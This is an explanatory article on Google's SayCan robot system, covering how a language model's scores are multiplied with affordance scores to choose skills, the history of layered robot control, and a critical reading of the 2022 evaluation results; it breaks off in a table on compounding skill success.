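# SayCan and the division of robot work between language models and low-level controllers

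## Why divide a robot's work between a language model and a controller?

SayCan is a method for getting a robot to carry out requests in ordinary language. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) tried it on a wheeled robot with one arm in an office kitchen. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, scores how well each action would help with a request. A second score estimates whether the robot can do that action now, and separate software moves the robot. Engineers had been splitting robot control into layers since the 1960s, but using a language model in the top layer was new.

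Suppose somebody in that kitchen tells the robot, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" One reply a language model may produce, in an example from Ahn and colleagues, is "You could try using a vacuum cleaner." That is doubtful advice for a liquid, and no use at all to a robot without a vacuum cleaner. The software that moves the arm has the opposite gap. It can close a gripper on a sponge, but nothing in it connects a spill with a sponge. What would help is a short list of things this robot can really do: find a sponge, pick it up, bring it to the person. (It had no skill for wiping, so the person does the wiping.)

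The planner turns a request into steps, and the controller turns each step into motion. Grounding means tying a language model's output to what is present and possible in the robot's surroundings. Without grounding, the model may suggest using a vacuum cleaner when the robot doesn't have one.

### The parts and their names

A language model is a probability distribution over text. It builds up the probability of a passage one piece at a time, each piece conditional on everything before it:

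p(w₀, w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₀) × p(w₁ | w₀) × … × p(wₙ | w₀, …, wₙ₋₁)

A chatbot writes its reply by drawing pieces of text from this distribution one after another. The same probabilities can also rank sentences that somebody else wrote. After a request about a spill, for example, "find a sponge" should be more probable than "find an apple". SayCan uses the model to rank sentences like these. In both uses, whether the room contains a sponge doesn't affect the probabilities unless somebody includes that fact in the text.

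A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images as input, so a photograph of the counter can affect its output directly. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns images and an instruction into robot motions, so one network does most or all of the job.

A skill is a short action that people can ask for by name, such as "pick up the sponge", along with the controller that carries it out. Controllers are either learned or classical. SayCan used a learned policy to pick up objects and classical methods to drive around and put them down.

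A classical controller works from explicit geometry, physics and optimisation. Its best-known component is motion planning. In *Integrated Task and Motion Planning*, Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues (2020) describe a robot with d joints by its configuration q, a point in a d-dimensional space, and define a function F(q) that equals 1 where the robot collides with nothing and 0 elsewhere. The motion planner looks for a continuous path from the starting configuration to a goal configuration along which F always equals 1. Inverse kinematics solves a narrower problem, finding joint angles that put the gripper at a given position and orientation. Model predictive control uses a physical model to work out the best commands for the next short stretch of time, carries out only the first, then measures again and recalculates. A navigation stack is a set of programs that keeps a map, estimates where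 the robot is on it, plans a route and steers around obstacles.

A learned policy is a neural network trained to turn observations into motions. It may learn by imitating human demonstrations or by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. Reinforcement learning also yields a value function, which estimates the future reward to expect from the present state. If a successful attempt earns 1, a failed one earns 0, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the expected reward is 1 × P(success) + 0 × P(failure), which equals the probability of success.

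Ahn and colleagues treat this number as an affordance, the psychologist James Gibson's word for what surroundings offer a creature to do. A chair, for example, offers sitting to a person of roughly the right size. SayCan narrows the idea to an affordance score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely a skill is to succeed from the robot's current state.

### Why a slow model fits only at the top

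Different parts of a robot's control run at different rates. A motor loop compares where a joint is with where it should be and corrects the difference, typically hundreds or thousands of times a second. Motion commands, such as a new target for the gripper, arrive several to tens of times a second, and plans change over seconds.

A planner that takes one second per answer is too slow for a motor loop that needs a correction every two milliseconds. The loop would miss 500 corrections while waiting for each answer, and an arm moving at half a metre per second would travel 50 centimetres uncorrected, most of the depth of a kitchen counter. The same planner is fast enough to choose between the sponge and the apple, where the delay only makes the robot start a second later.

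The robot can stop and wait for the planner, which may be acceptable on a tidy table where nothing else moves. But an arm holding up a full cup still needs its motor loop while it waits, and if the cup starts to slip, the robot has to react before the next plan arrives.

A controller must also be fast every time, not just on average. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) requires every pass of the controller's calculation to finish within a fixed time, short enough to keep the feedback stable. A language model that usually answers quickly but sometimes writes a long answer will sometimes miss that limit. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) also gives the strict timing of low-level control as a reason for pairing a language-model planner with specialised controllers.

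People seem to control their own movements in a similar way. *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures* (Nakahira, Liu et al., 2021) gives the example of following a bumpy trail. A slow but accurate and flexible layer follows the trail, while a fast but rigid and inaccurate layer handles the bumps, and neither would do the other's task well.

Gat defines "fast" and "slow" relative to the rate at which the surroundings change, and concedes that the planner could be part of the controller if it were fast enough or the world slow enough. In 1998 nobody could build such a planner for realistic settings. The argument from time scales therefore depends on computing speed and weakens as models get faster. Faster models don't weaken the argument from knowledge, because a controller without information about spills would still need to get it from another source.

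### Layered robots before language models

Shakey was the first robot with a layered control system, according to *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), a retrospective co-written by two of the robot's builders. The Stanford Research Institute worked on the robot from 1966 to 1972. It was an electronics rack on wheels with a television camera and no arm, and it operated in half a dozen rooms furnished with large painted blocks.

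In the lowest layer of Shakey's software, actions such as ROLL and PAN drove the robot's hardware. The layer above contained routines such as GOTHRUDOOR, each written as a table of conditions and actions. The program checked the table from the top, carried out the action for the first condition that held, and then started again, so one failed attempt did not end the routine. Above these routines was STRIPS, a symbolic planner that searched over logical statements about the world. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) described a STRIPS plan as a sequence of preprogrammed actions. The top layer, PLANEX, ran the plan, detected when something had gone wrong, and replanned from there.

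STRIPS had a description of each action, with its preconditions, a list of facts to delete afterwards and a list of facts to add. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, reprints a small example with two actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Delete | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through door d from room r1 to room r2 | Robot in r1; d connects r1 and r2 | Robot in r1 | Robot in r2 |
| Push box b through door d from room r1 to room r2 | Robot in r1; b in r1; d connects r1 and r2 | Robot in r1; b in r1 | Robot in r2; b in r2 |

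The robot is in room 1, a box is in room 2, and the goal is to have a box in room 1. STRIPS works backwards from the goal. It tries to prove the goal from its list of facts and fails, then looks for an action whose "add" list contains the missing fact. Pushing the box through the door into room 1 would add that fact. The only unmet precondition for the push is that the robot be in room 2, so getting it there becomes the new goal, and going through the door achieves it. The plan is to go through the door and push the box back.

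By the mid-1980s this style of robot had a poor reputation. Gat describes the standard scheme as sense, plan, act, with information flowing one way only, and lists two troubles with it. The world may change while the planner is working, and one step with an unexpected result leaves the later steps running in the wrong situation. A researcher then has to chase the robot to reach the emergency stop button. (Shakey fits the description badly, since PLANEX did check results. Most of the research effort of the period, on Gat's account, went into planning and world models all the same.)

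Rodney Brooks's 1986 subsumption architecture went to the other extreme and used no plans. It stacked simple behaviours and let upper ones override lower ones. Its robots moved quickly and avoided collisions well. The most ambitious, Herbert, fetched soda cans in an office, a task that SayCan's robot would take up three decades later. Gat found no record of Herbert ever completing a retrieval flawlessly. Tooth, a small robot from 1989, collected foam coffee cups over dozens of trials without failing, but its program had to be rewritten to give it a different job.

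At least three groups then independently arrived at a three-layer compromise. In the version Gat describes, the bottom layer holds fast feedback loops that keep almost no memory. The middle layer, the sequencer, stores a record of what has happened and selects which loop to run. The top layer, the deliberator, runs slow computations about the future, such as search. Gat's robot Alfred used this design at a 1993 contest in which robots had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it, and it was the only entrant to finish. Its deliberator was a simple exhaustive search of a small map. Alfred also had no sensor for detecting coffeepots, so somebody had to tell it when one was near.

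SayCan's language model fills two roles in this scheme. It deliberates by working out what the request calls for, and it does the sequencer's job by picking the next skill each time one finishes.

Research on task and motion planning addressed a different problem, that a logically valid plan can be geometrically impossible. Garrett and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to put a pot on a particular burner. The obvious plan is to move to the pot, pick it up, carry it to the burner and put it down. The planner must then find specific values for the grasp, the placement and the paths. If a kettle is on the burner, no such values exist, and the plan has to change so that the robot moves the kettle first. These methods therefore search for the sequence of actions and the motions together.

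### What people had to write by hand

All these planners depended on a person describing the world in advance. Garrett and colleagues use a toy kitchen with one robot, a pizza, a book and four locations. Five variables record where the robot is, where the pizza and the book are, what the robot is holding and whether the pizza is cooked. Even this kitchen has 4 × 5 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 600 possible states. The planner can cook a pizza only because a person has written a "cook" action, with the precondition that the object is on the stove and the effect that it is cooked. The basic form of the problem also assumes that actions always have their expected results, that the planner knows the complete state of the world, and that every object is a rigid body of known shape. Extensions relax some of these assumptions.

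For a symbolic planner to handle the spilled drink, someone would have to write a symbol for a wet surface, an action that dries it, a rule that sponges work for this and apples do not, and some way of translating "can you help?" into a formula describing a dry table. Shakey's users had to supply their goals as formulas in logic. Another request, perhaps for a snack after a workout, would require more symbols, actions and rules. *High-Level Planning in a Mobile Robot Domain* (Wilkins, 1986) is mostly about the problems that arose in encoding the world of a single indoor robot for a symbolic planner, and the extensions needed to solve them.

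Ahn and colleagues make the same complaint, that the classical methods "require explicit primitives and constraints". They hoped a language model would supply some of the knowledge that people had been writing by hand. Because the model was trained on a vast amount of text about kitchens, it can take a request as the person phrased it and already associates spills with sponges. People still had to name the skills and build a controller for each.

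Planning with a language model instead of a STRIPS planner also meant losing a guarantee. A STRIPS plan is correct if its description of the world is correct, because the planner has proved that each step's preconditions hold. A language model generates a plan as probable text, without such a proof. Its plan may well be better anyway, because the hand-written description was often wrong or missing.

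### What passes down, what comes back up, and who can refuse

Whatever occupies the layers, anyone who builds such a robot has to answer three questions about the boundary between them.

Systems differ in what they pass down to the controller. STRIPS passed the name of a routine with its arguments, such as which door and which rooms. Gat's sequencer passed the choice of a feedback loop and some parameters for it. SayCan passes the name of a skill, such as "pick up the sponge", and leaves the grip, speed and force to the controller. This is convenient unless the request depends on one of them.

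Gat argues that nobody can write robot software that never fails, so engineers should write software that always detects its own failures and let the layers above recover. Detecting failure is hard, though. Sampling-based motion planners, one of the two most widely used kinds, cannot prove that no path exists, as Garrett and colleagues point out. They can report only that they have not found one yet, so the planner above has to decide how long to wait before trying something else, such as moving a kettle that may be in the way.

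When a language model directs a robot, some other part of the robot, or a person, has to be able to reject its commands. STRIPS tested an action's preconditions before putting it in a plan, but a language model makes no such test on its own. Two critics of subsumption, whom Gat quotes, objected to a design in which authority ran only from the top: "Sometimes the low level should override higher levels." Alfred ran a safety routine at all times, beneath everything else. It slowed the robot near obstacles, stopped it when one came very close, and backed it away after a collision, whatever the upper layers had selected.

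## How does SayCan choose the next action?

SayCan gives every skill on its list two scores, multiplies them, and runs the skill with the highest product. It then scores the whole list again from wherever the robot has ended up.

### The rule

Ahn and colleagues start with an instruction i in ordinary words, the current state s of the robot and its surroundings, and a list of skills. Each skill has a short description ℓ, such as "find a sponge", and an affordance score, written p(success | s, ℓ). They want to know something slightly different, the chance that running the skill moves the instruction forward. A skill either succeeds or fails, so that chance has two parts:

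p(progress) = p(progress | success) × p(success) + p(progress | failure) × p(failure)

They assume that a failed skill makes no progress, which removes the second part. They also assume that a successful skill makes progress with probability p(ℓ | i), the probability the language model assigns to the skill's description as the next step after the instruction. What remains is the rule:

p(progress | i, s, ℓ) ∝ p(success | s, ℓ) × p(ℓ | i)

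The sign ∝ means "proportional to". SayCan picks the skill with the largest product, so multiplying every skill's score by the same constant doesn't change the choice.

Neither assumption is quite true. The rule counts a failed action as zero, whether the gripper misses a cup or makes things worse by knocking it over. The language model's number is also the probability that a phrase comes next, which differs from the chance that an action helps. If someone wants a can thrown away and a sponge brought over, in either order, starting with either would certainly help, but the model has to divide its probability between them, so they can't both get more than half. The ranking is usually unaffected, but the products shouldn't be read as literal probabilities.

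The rule also relies on estimating the two factors separately. In the basic version of SayCan, the language model receives no description of the room, and the affordance score doesn't depend on the request. This can work well when somebody asks for a soda, because the language model may rate Coke, Pepsi and 7up about equally, and the affordance score then favors the nearest can. It works less well when the meaning of the request depends on the room. One of the test instructions was "I left something on the table, can you throw it away?", and a language model can't tell from that sentence which object to look for.

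### Scoring a list instead of writing an answer

The planner in the main experiments was PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). SayCan scores each skill's description by multiplying the probabilities PaLM assigns to its pieces. In a made-up example, "pick up the sponge" gets 0.60 for "pick", 0.99 for "up", 0.98 for "the" and 0.95 for "sponge", for a score of 0.55. "Find a sponge" gets 0.33 × 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.30.

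A language model generating text freely could produce a reply that isn't on the robot's list of actions. In an example from Ahn and colleagues, a model asked how a robot would bring an apple may output a plan to go to a shop. Ichter and Hausman (2022), in *Towards Helpful Robots*, Google's own account of the project for a general audience, report that a model called FLAN produced an apology for the spilled drink: "I'm sorry, I didn't mean to spill it." A controller couldn't run either reply. SayCan can't select such replies because it computes probabilities only for the actions on its list. Ichter and Hausman also count this as a safety benefit, since it prevents the robot from attempting unlisted actions, but the benefit is limited because SayCan can still choose the wrong action from the list.

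Scoring every option also lets a person check whether a bad choice came from the language score or the affordance score. Another approach lets the model write a step freely and then matches it to the most similar skill. This also selects a skill from the list, but it doesn't produce probabilities for the alternatives that could be multiplied by their affordance scores.

The exact wording matters a good deal because a model may spread its probability over "get a sponge", "fetch a sponge" and "find a sponge", when only the last is on the robot's list of skills. Ahn and colleagues therefore put 17 worked examples in the prompt, the text that precedes every request, to steer the model towards the robot's vocabulary. In the examples, a person asks a question such as "How would you bring me an orange?" and the robot answers with numbered steps. Numbering the steps and putting each on its own line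 both helped. Misspelled skill names, or "a" where "an" belonged, could spoil a score, and examples that mentioned apples too often biased the model towards apples. The request itself could contain spelling mistakes, since SayCan never scores it.

The examples also show the model when to stop. In a text-only simulator, SayCan produced a correct and properly ended plan for 10% of 50 instructions without examples and for 88% with all 17 examples.

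Scoring requires the model to evaluate every description on the list at every step, and it limits the plan to skills on that list. *Grounded Decoding* (2023) loosened this limit by combining the language score with the robot's score for each piece of text, whereas SayCan combines them only once per skill. The planner could then compose steps from an open vocabulary.

### The loop

Each round of SayCan runs as follows:

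1. The language model scores every skill's description, given the instruction and the steps chosen so far.
2. The affordance functions score every skill from the robot's present state.
3. SayCan multiplies each pair of scores and picks the skill with the highest product.
4. That skill's controller moves the robot.
5. SayCan adds the skill's description to the prompt and starts again at step 1, unless the winning option was "done".

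Both factors change between rounds. After n steps, the language score is p(ℓ | i, ℓ₀, …, ℓₙ₋₁), where ℓ₀ to ℓₙ₋₁ are the steps already chosen. A prompt that ends in "1. find a sponge" therefore makes "pick up the sponge" more probable. The other factor changes because the robot has moved and its camera shows something new.

The affordance scores depend on where the robot actually is, while the prompt records only the actions SayCan chose. SayCan adds "pick up the sponge" to the prompt even if the sponge slipped out of the gripper. Later systems tried to fix this weakness.

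In one variant of SayCan, the language model first writes a sentence in its own words about what the person wants, and SayCan adds that sentence to the prompt before ranking the skills. The sentence can influence the choice, but SayCan still chooses a skill from the list.

### Which part does what

The test robot came from Everyday Robots, a sister company of Google. Its arm had seven joints and a two-fingered gripper, and it worked among 15 kinds of object and five known locations: two counters, a table, a trash can and the place where the user was. The lower layer was a mixture, and so were the affordance scores:

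| Skill | Wording on the list | Controller | Affordance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | "pick up the sponge" | Learned policy that imitates human demonstrations | Learned value v, rescaled: (v − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2), cut off at 0 and 1 |
| Going to a place or object | "go to the table", "find a sponge" | Classical navigation stack, with object locations known in advance | Distance d in metres: (100 − d) / 100, cut off at 0 and 1 |
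| Placing | "put down the sponge" | Classical motion planning | Always 1.0 |
| Stopping | "done" | None | Always 0.1 |

Picking is the only skill here whose score depends on what the camera shows, although the general description of SayCan suggests that every skill has a trained value function. Ahn and colleagues present this mixture of scoring methods as a sign of flexibility, since the rule accepts any score between 0 and 1, whatever its source. But the fact that the rule accepts these scores doesn't show that they are comparable.

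To "find a sponge", the robot's navigation stack drove to the sponge's coordinates. The robot didn't have to search because the project was mainly about planning, and it was given the objects' coordinates from the start. The distance score stays between 0.9 and 1.0 within ten metres, so it mostly breaks near-ties in favour of the closer object. It also gives 1.0 to the place where the robot is already standing, so Ahn and colleagues had to add a rule that a skill the robot has already completed, such as driving to the table in front of it, cannot be chosen again.

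To place an object, the software plans the gripper's path in three-dimensional space (Cartesian motion planning) rather than in joint angles. The arm follows the path until the gripper touches a supporting surface, and then the gripper opens. The team had a learned skill for standing objects upright, but it made sense only for objects with a right way up, such as a water bottle, and not for a bag of chips. The team had also trained its policies without an object already in the gripper, so they were poorly suited to the second half of a pick-and-place task.

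The fixed 1.0 for placing means that the score never objects to putting down an object the robot isn't holding. Ahn and colleagues found the language model sufficient here, because text about putting something down normally follows text about picking it up. (Elsewhere in the same appendix they describe a placing score based on the state of the gripper, which doesn't match the constant they print.)

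SayCan gives "done", the option to stop, an affordance score of 0.1 so that an option remains when no skill is feasible. It chooses "done" over a skill with an affordance score of 1.0 only if the language model rates "done" more than ten times as probable. This can keep the robot from stopping too early. In one run, the robot had to deliver two sodas. The language model rated stopping after the first as more probable than continuing, but the affordance scores outweighed the difference.

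The team trained 551 skills in seven families, but SayCan used only some of them. They left out knocking objects over and moving one object next to another because longer household tasks rarely need either. They also left out opening drawers at first because the skill was too unreliable. When they added drawers later, they set the affordance score with a simple rule that treats every drawer skill as possible if the robot is next to the drawer.

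### Training the picking skill

Over 11 months, operators used virtual-reality controllers to steer a fleet of 10 robots through 68,000 demonstrations. Learned policies then made 276,000 attempts on their own, and the team kept the 12,000 successful ones. Three people judged each attempt from a video, and it counted as a success if two of them agreed. The team also discarded attempts in which the robot hit its surroundings or disturbed objects unrelated to the skill.

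A neural network learned to reproduce the motions in these recordings, a method called behaviour cloning. It takes a camera image and the skill's description, converted into a list of numbers, and outputs movements of the arm and gripper. The same network performs many skills, and the description determines which one. SayCan therefore uses the phrase "pick up the sponge" both as a candidate for the language model to score and as an input to the controller.

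Behaviour cloning produces motions but doesn't estimate whether they will work. To get that estimate, Ahn and colleagues trained a second network by reinforcement learning in a simulated kitchen, using image processing to make the simulated pictures look more like photographs. This network estimates Q(s, a), the expected reward if the robot makes motion a in state s and then continues with the skill. The reward comes only at the end of an attempt. Training passes information about the outcome back to earlier moments by adjusting each estimate towards the reward plus the estimate for the next moment. After enough attempts, the network gives a high estimate to a gripper hovering over a sponge, well before the gripper closes.

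The value of a state is the highest estimate for any available motion, v(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a). There are too many possible motions to check them all, so the software samples a batch, keeps those with the highest estimates, samples again near them, and repeats. Training the value function took about 100 hours on 16 of Google's specialised chips, with 6,000 ordinary processors supplying simulated attempts and training targets. Behaviour cloning took 27 hours on the same number of chips and worked with images half the size of those the value function needed.

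One network moves the arm, and another, trained mostly on simulated experience, estimates whether the arm will succeed. That estimate belongs to a different policy from the one that does the picking. Ahn and colleagues used two networks because behaviour cloning succeeded more often at the time, but only reinforcement learning gave them value functions. This is a sensible workaround, but it weakens the claim that the affordance score is a probability of success. The raw values also needed correcting. They tended to sit near one level when a pick was impossible and near a higher level when it succeeded. The team set the bottom of the scale at 0.2 and the top at 0.5 by trial, so a raw value of 0.5, which in theory means an even chance, is treated as certain success.

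### A spilled drink, worked through

The following numbers are illustrative. Someone has spilled a drink, the sponge is 4 metres away, and the robot's camera shows a counter with no sponge on it. The raw value for picking is 0.21, which rescales to (0.21 − 0.2) / 0.3 = 0.033. The distance score for the sponge is (100 − 4) / 100 = 0.96.

| Skill | Language score | Affordance score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
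| Pick up the sponge | 0.55 | 0.033 | 0.018 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.288 |
| Put down the sponge | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.030 |
| Done | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

The language model on its own would have sent the gripper down towards an empty counter. With the affordance scores included, "find a sponge" wins easily, and the robot drives to the sponge. (Putting down a sponge that the robot doesn't have comes second, ahead of picking one up, thanks to the fixed 1.0.)

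When the robot arrives, its camera shows the sponge, and the raw value for picking it up rises to 0.41, which rescales to 0.70. The prompt now includes "find a sponge", so the language model gives picking up the sponge a score of 0.80. Multiplying the two gives 0.56. "Find a sponge" is no longer eligible, so the robot moves its arm to pick up the sponge.

Google Research's *PaLM-SayCan*, an online demonstration, shows scores from actual runs of the variant that first writes down what the person wants. When a person asks for something to clean up a spilled orange soda, "find a sponge" has a combined score of 1.00 and the runner-up, "find an orange soda", has 0.14. The robot then picks up the sponge, brings it to the person, puts it down and stops. The top option scores 1.00 in every round, including the last, where it is "done". Because "done" has a fixed affordance of 0.1, its product could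 never exceed 0.1, so the page presumably divides all the scores by the highest one, and a displayed 1.00 means only that the option ranked first.

Another request in the demonstration was to put the spilled soda in the trash. Once the robot is holding the soda, "go to the trash" scores highest at 1.00, and "put down the orange soda" comes second at 0.07. The robot could put the soda down at that point, so that action ranks lower only because of its low language score.

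### What the arithmetic hides

The derivation behind the multiplication is sound if both factors are what their names suggest. In the real system, though, a corrected output from a neural network is compared with a measure of distance and two constants, all on scales that people chose. In the sponge example, picking would have beaten driving at any raw value above about 0.36. If the team had set the bottom of the scale at 0 instead of 0.2, that threshold would have been about 0.26. At a raw value of 0.30, then, the robot would drive under the original setting and pick under the other, even in the same room with the same networks. Different constants could well have suited a different kitchen or a later version of the value function.

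SayCan also chooses one step at a time, without checking whether that step leaves the robot able to do the next. Because the robot has only one arm, to take chips out of a drawer, close it and bring the chips to someone, it has to put the chips on the counter, shut the drawer and pick the chips up again. The affordance score for taking out the chips doesn't account for the hand needing to be free two steps later. The language model has to supply the right order, using the examples in its prompt and whatever it learned about drawers from its training text. One alternative is to multiply feasibility scores along a whole sequence of skills, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) does.

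SayCan chooses only from the options on its list. If wiping the table is not on the list, SayCan never scores it, even if the language model would rate it by far the best next step after a spill. SayCan also has no minimum score, so it chooses the option with the highest product even when every option is poor. The closest it can come to refusing is to choose "done".

Adding a skill takes a description, a controller, an affordance score and usually an example or two for the prompt, but the language model doesn't need retraining. The controller takes the most work, judging by the 68,000 demonstrations.

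### The tabletop version

Google also released a small version of SayCan that anybody could run, with a simulated arm, coloured blocks and bowls. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, replaces PaLM, and a learned policy called CLIPort picks and places the blocks. CLIPort has no value function, so the affordance score comes from an object detector. The score is 1 if the detector finds both the block and the place it should go, and 0 otherwise, except that the action "done" gets 0.2.

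The list in the code, which one user reposted under the title *use knowledge and ground truth to improve reliability of LMM generated contents*, has 53 actions. Of these, 52 pair one of four blocks with one of 13 destinations (the four blocks again, four bowls, four corners and the middle of the table), and the last is "done". GPT-3 scores all 53 in every round, for up to five rounds. According to a comment in the code, each option needs a separate call to the model, which can be expensive, so a smaller model is better for testing. After multiplying the scores, the program divides each product by the highest one, as Google's online demonstration seems to do.

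More importantly, this version runs the detector once and chooses the entire plan before moving the arm, whereas the original SayCan on the kitchen robot observed the scene again before each choice. The affordance scores don't change during planning, so a block that the plan has already sent to a corner still counts as available, and only the growing prompt makes GPT-3 less likely to choose it again. If CLIPort drops a block, the remaining steps go ahead as planned.

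A 0-or-1 score also gives less information than a graded one. It removes actions that involve missing objects and leaves the language model to rank the rest. It can't distinguish a block in the open from one wedged behind a bowl, whereas a value function might. *Semantic Skill Grounding for Embodied Instruction-Following in Cross-Domain Environments* (2024) made a similar substitution in a version of SayCan rebuilt for comparison in VirtualHome, a simulated household.

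## How well did SayCan work, and which half failed?

In a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, SayCan chose a valid plan for 84% of requests and completed 74% of all requests. In a real office kitchen, it chose a valid plan for 81% and completed 60%. These scores are from 2022 and no longer show what robots can do. They still help to locate SayCan's failures, because Ahn and colleagues scored the plan and the robot's performance separately, then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

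### The test

The test had 101 instructions in seven families.

| Family | Number | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill | 15 | Wording of one action | "let go of the coke can" |
| Nouns | 15 | A vaguer word for the object or place | "bring me a fruit" |
| Verbs | 15 | A less direct word for the action | "restock the rice chips on the far counter" |
| Structured | 15 | Nothing: the request spells out the steps | "pick up the apple and bring it to me" |
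| Embodiment | 11 | Where the robot starts and what it holds | "put the coke can down on the far counter" |
| Crowd-sourced | 15 | Ordinary people's phrasing | "Redbull is my favorite drink, can I have one please?" |
| Long-horizon | 15 | Many steps | "bring me an apple, a coke, and water bottle" |

Three people judged whether each plan, a list of chosen skills, could achieve the request, and the plan counted as valid if two of them said it could. Three people also watched the robot and judged by the same two-out-of-three rule whether it had done the job. Any workable order was acceptable, so a robot asked to bring a sponge and tidy a table could do either first.

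The instructions were suited to what the robot could do. Some came from people in the office kitchen who knew its abilities. Others came from online workers who read a description of an outcome, such as an apple having moved in front of them, and wrote how they would have asked for it. None of the 101 instructions requires the robot to wipe a table. The scores therefore measure performance on tasks within SayCan's repertoire. Ahn and colleagues name the range and ability of the skills as the main bottleneck.

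### From the mock kitchen to the real one

| | Valid plan | Task completed | Completed per 100 valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen | 84% | 74% | 88 |
| Real kitchen | 81% | 60% | 74 |

Moving from the mock kitchen to the real one lowered the planning success rate by 3 percentage points and the execution success rate by 14, so the skills generalised worse than the planning did. That makes sense, since the controllers had to act in the new room, while the language model received the same words in both places and only the affordance scores could change with the room. Picking is the most likely cause of the drop in execution, because its learned policy was trained in the mock kitchen. But this is a guess, since the overall scores don't separate the controllers.

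The samples are also small. A three-point difference is about three requests, which could easily be luck. The fourteen-point loss is roughly two standard errors if we treat the two sets of runs as independent, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### What each part contributed

Ahn and colleagues compared SayCan with four cut-down versions in the mock kitchen. Two lacked the affordance scores and two lacked the planner.

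| Version | How it chose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full SayCan | Language score × affordance score | 84% valid plans |
| No value functions | Highest language score alone | 67% valid plans |
| Free writing | Model writes a step, software finds the most similar skill | 74% valid plans |
| No planner, whole request | Learned policy receives the person's sentence | 0% completed |
| No planner, nearest skill | Software runs the one skill most like the sentence | 9% completed |

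The two bottom rows are weaker evidence than they look. They confirm that a request with several steps needs something to divide it up, but few people doubted that. A policy trained on short commands was unlikely to handle "I spilled my coke", and running one skill can't fetch anything from across a room. The nearest-skill version's 9% came entirely from the single-skill family, where it scored 60%.

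In the middle rows, which leave out affordance scores, free writing did better than scoring the fixed list by 7 points. Scoring a list therefore seems to help only when combined with affordance scores. But matching each freely written step to a skill can lose the context. In one of the team's examples, the person wanted something healthy to drink, the model wrote "find a drink", and the software matched that to "find a coke can".

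Affordances mattered most in the embodiment family, where SayCan planned 64% of requests correctly with value functions and 18% without them. This is because the right first step depends on where the robot is and what it is holding, which the request doesn't specify. When asked to "put the coke can down on the far counter", the robot might start beside the person with an empty gripper, at the table with the can in hand, or at the far counter holding the can. In one of the harder cases, the robot is holding a Coke can when someone asks it to move a sponge.

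This family has only 11 requests, so the difference is seven valid plans with value functions against two without. On the other 90 requests, the percentages imply that value functions raised the number of valid plans from about 66 to 78, or from 73% to 87%, a much smaller gain in percentage points.

### Did grounding nearly double performance?

With PaLM, planning success was 84% with grounding, compared with 67% and 74% for the non-grounded baselines. That is 1.25 and 1.14 times the baseline rates, which doesn't support Ahn and colleagues' claim that grounding "nearly doubles the performance over the non-grounded baselines".

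"Nearly doubles" roughly fits the first version of the paper, which used FLAN, an older Google model with 137 billion parameters, as the planner. With FLAN, SayCan planned 70% of requests correctly, 1.84 times the 38% it managed without value functions and 1.63 times the 43% with free writing. So the benefit of grounding shrank when the language model improved, presumably because PaLM already put the steps in a sensible order more often. The benefit did not shrink in the embodiment family, where the planner lacked information about the robot's situation that better language skills could not supply.

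### Where the plans went wrong

On long tasks, most failures came from the language model choosing "done" too early, for example after delivering the first of two objects. The low fixed affordance for "done" made this less likely but didn't prevent it. One successful nine-step plan nearly stopped at step 5.

SayCan also struggled with negation, such as a request for something from the table that isn't an apple. Ahn and colleagues trace this problem to language models in general. SayCan had trouble with indirect descriptions too, such as a drink with caffeine or a sugary drink. The variant that first writes down what the person wants has a worked example of negation in its prompt, in which the robot brings an energy bar to someone who asked for anything but fruit.

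Three of the families help separate understanding a request from ordering the steps. With FLAN as planner, SayCan got 100% of the structured requests right, 80% of those with unusual verbs and 60% of those with vague nouns. The structured requests match the verb requests but spell out the steps, so the drop from 100% to 80% comes from having to work out what "restock" or "compost" means. Ahn and colleagues attribute the lower score on nouns to the number of options, since the planner had 15 objects and five places to confuse but only six verbs.

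Other plans failed because the affordance score was wrong. Ahn and colleagues attribute most failures in the embodiment family to misjudged affordances, although affordances also helped most in that family. The planner gets information about the robot's state only from the value functions, which are sometimes wrong.

The drawer tasks, which the team added later, failed in the opposite way. SayCan planned all of them correctly and the robot completed 33%:

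| Request | Valid plan | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Put the Coke and the Pepsi in the drawer | 100% | 0% |
| Hide the 7up in the drawer | 100% | 83% |
| Put the Coke in the drawer | 100% | 17% |

Usually the robot hadn't opened the drawer far enough to put anything in, or didn't close it completely. The affordance score couldn't have warned the planner, because for drawers it depended only on where the robot stood. (The second and third requests need almost the same motions, so the gap between 83% and 17% suggests very few attempts at each.)

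### Sharing out the blame

Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the affordances. It would be easy to conclude that the language model was the weaker half. But the split covers only bad plans and leaves out every case in which the plan was fine and the robot failed to carry it out. Adding those cases gives this rough account of 100 requests:

| | Language model | Affordance score | Motion | Completed |
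|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen | 10 | 6 | 10 | 74 |
| Real kitchen | 12 | 7 | 21 | 60 |

The calculation assumes that the robot never completed a task from an invalid plan, and that the 65/35 split also held in the real kitchen. If so, the language model and the controllers each caused about half of the failures in the mock kitchen, and the controllers caused more than half in the real one.

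The same split between language-model errors and affordance errors appears with both the FLAN results, where 30% of plans were wrong, and the PaLM results, where 16% were. This is somewhat suspicious, because a much better language model should have accounted for a smaller share of the errors. Affordance errors may have fallen at the same rate as language-model errors, or the figure may have stayed in the text from the first version.

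### Eight steps in a row

A robot that brings someone two objects has to find, pick up, carry and put down each of them, which makes eight skills. If each skill succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the robot never recovers from a failure, the chance of completing all eight is p⁸:

| Success of each skill | Success over eight skills |
|---|---|
| 99% | 92% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 90% | 43% |
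| 80% | 17% |

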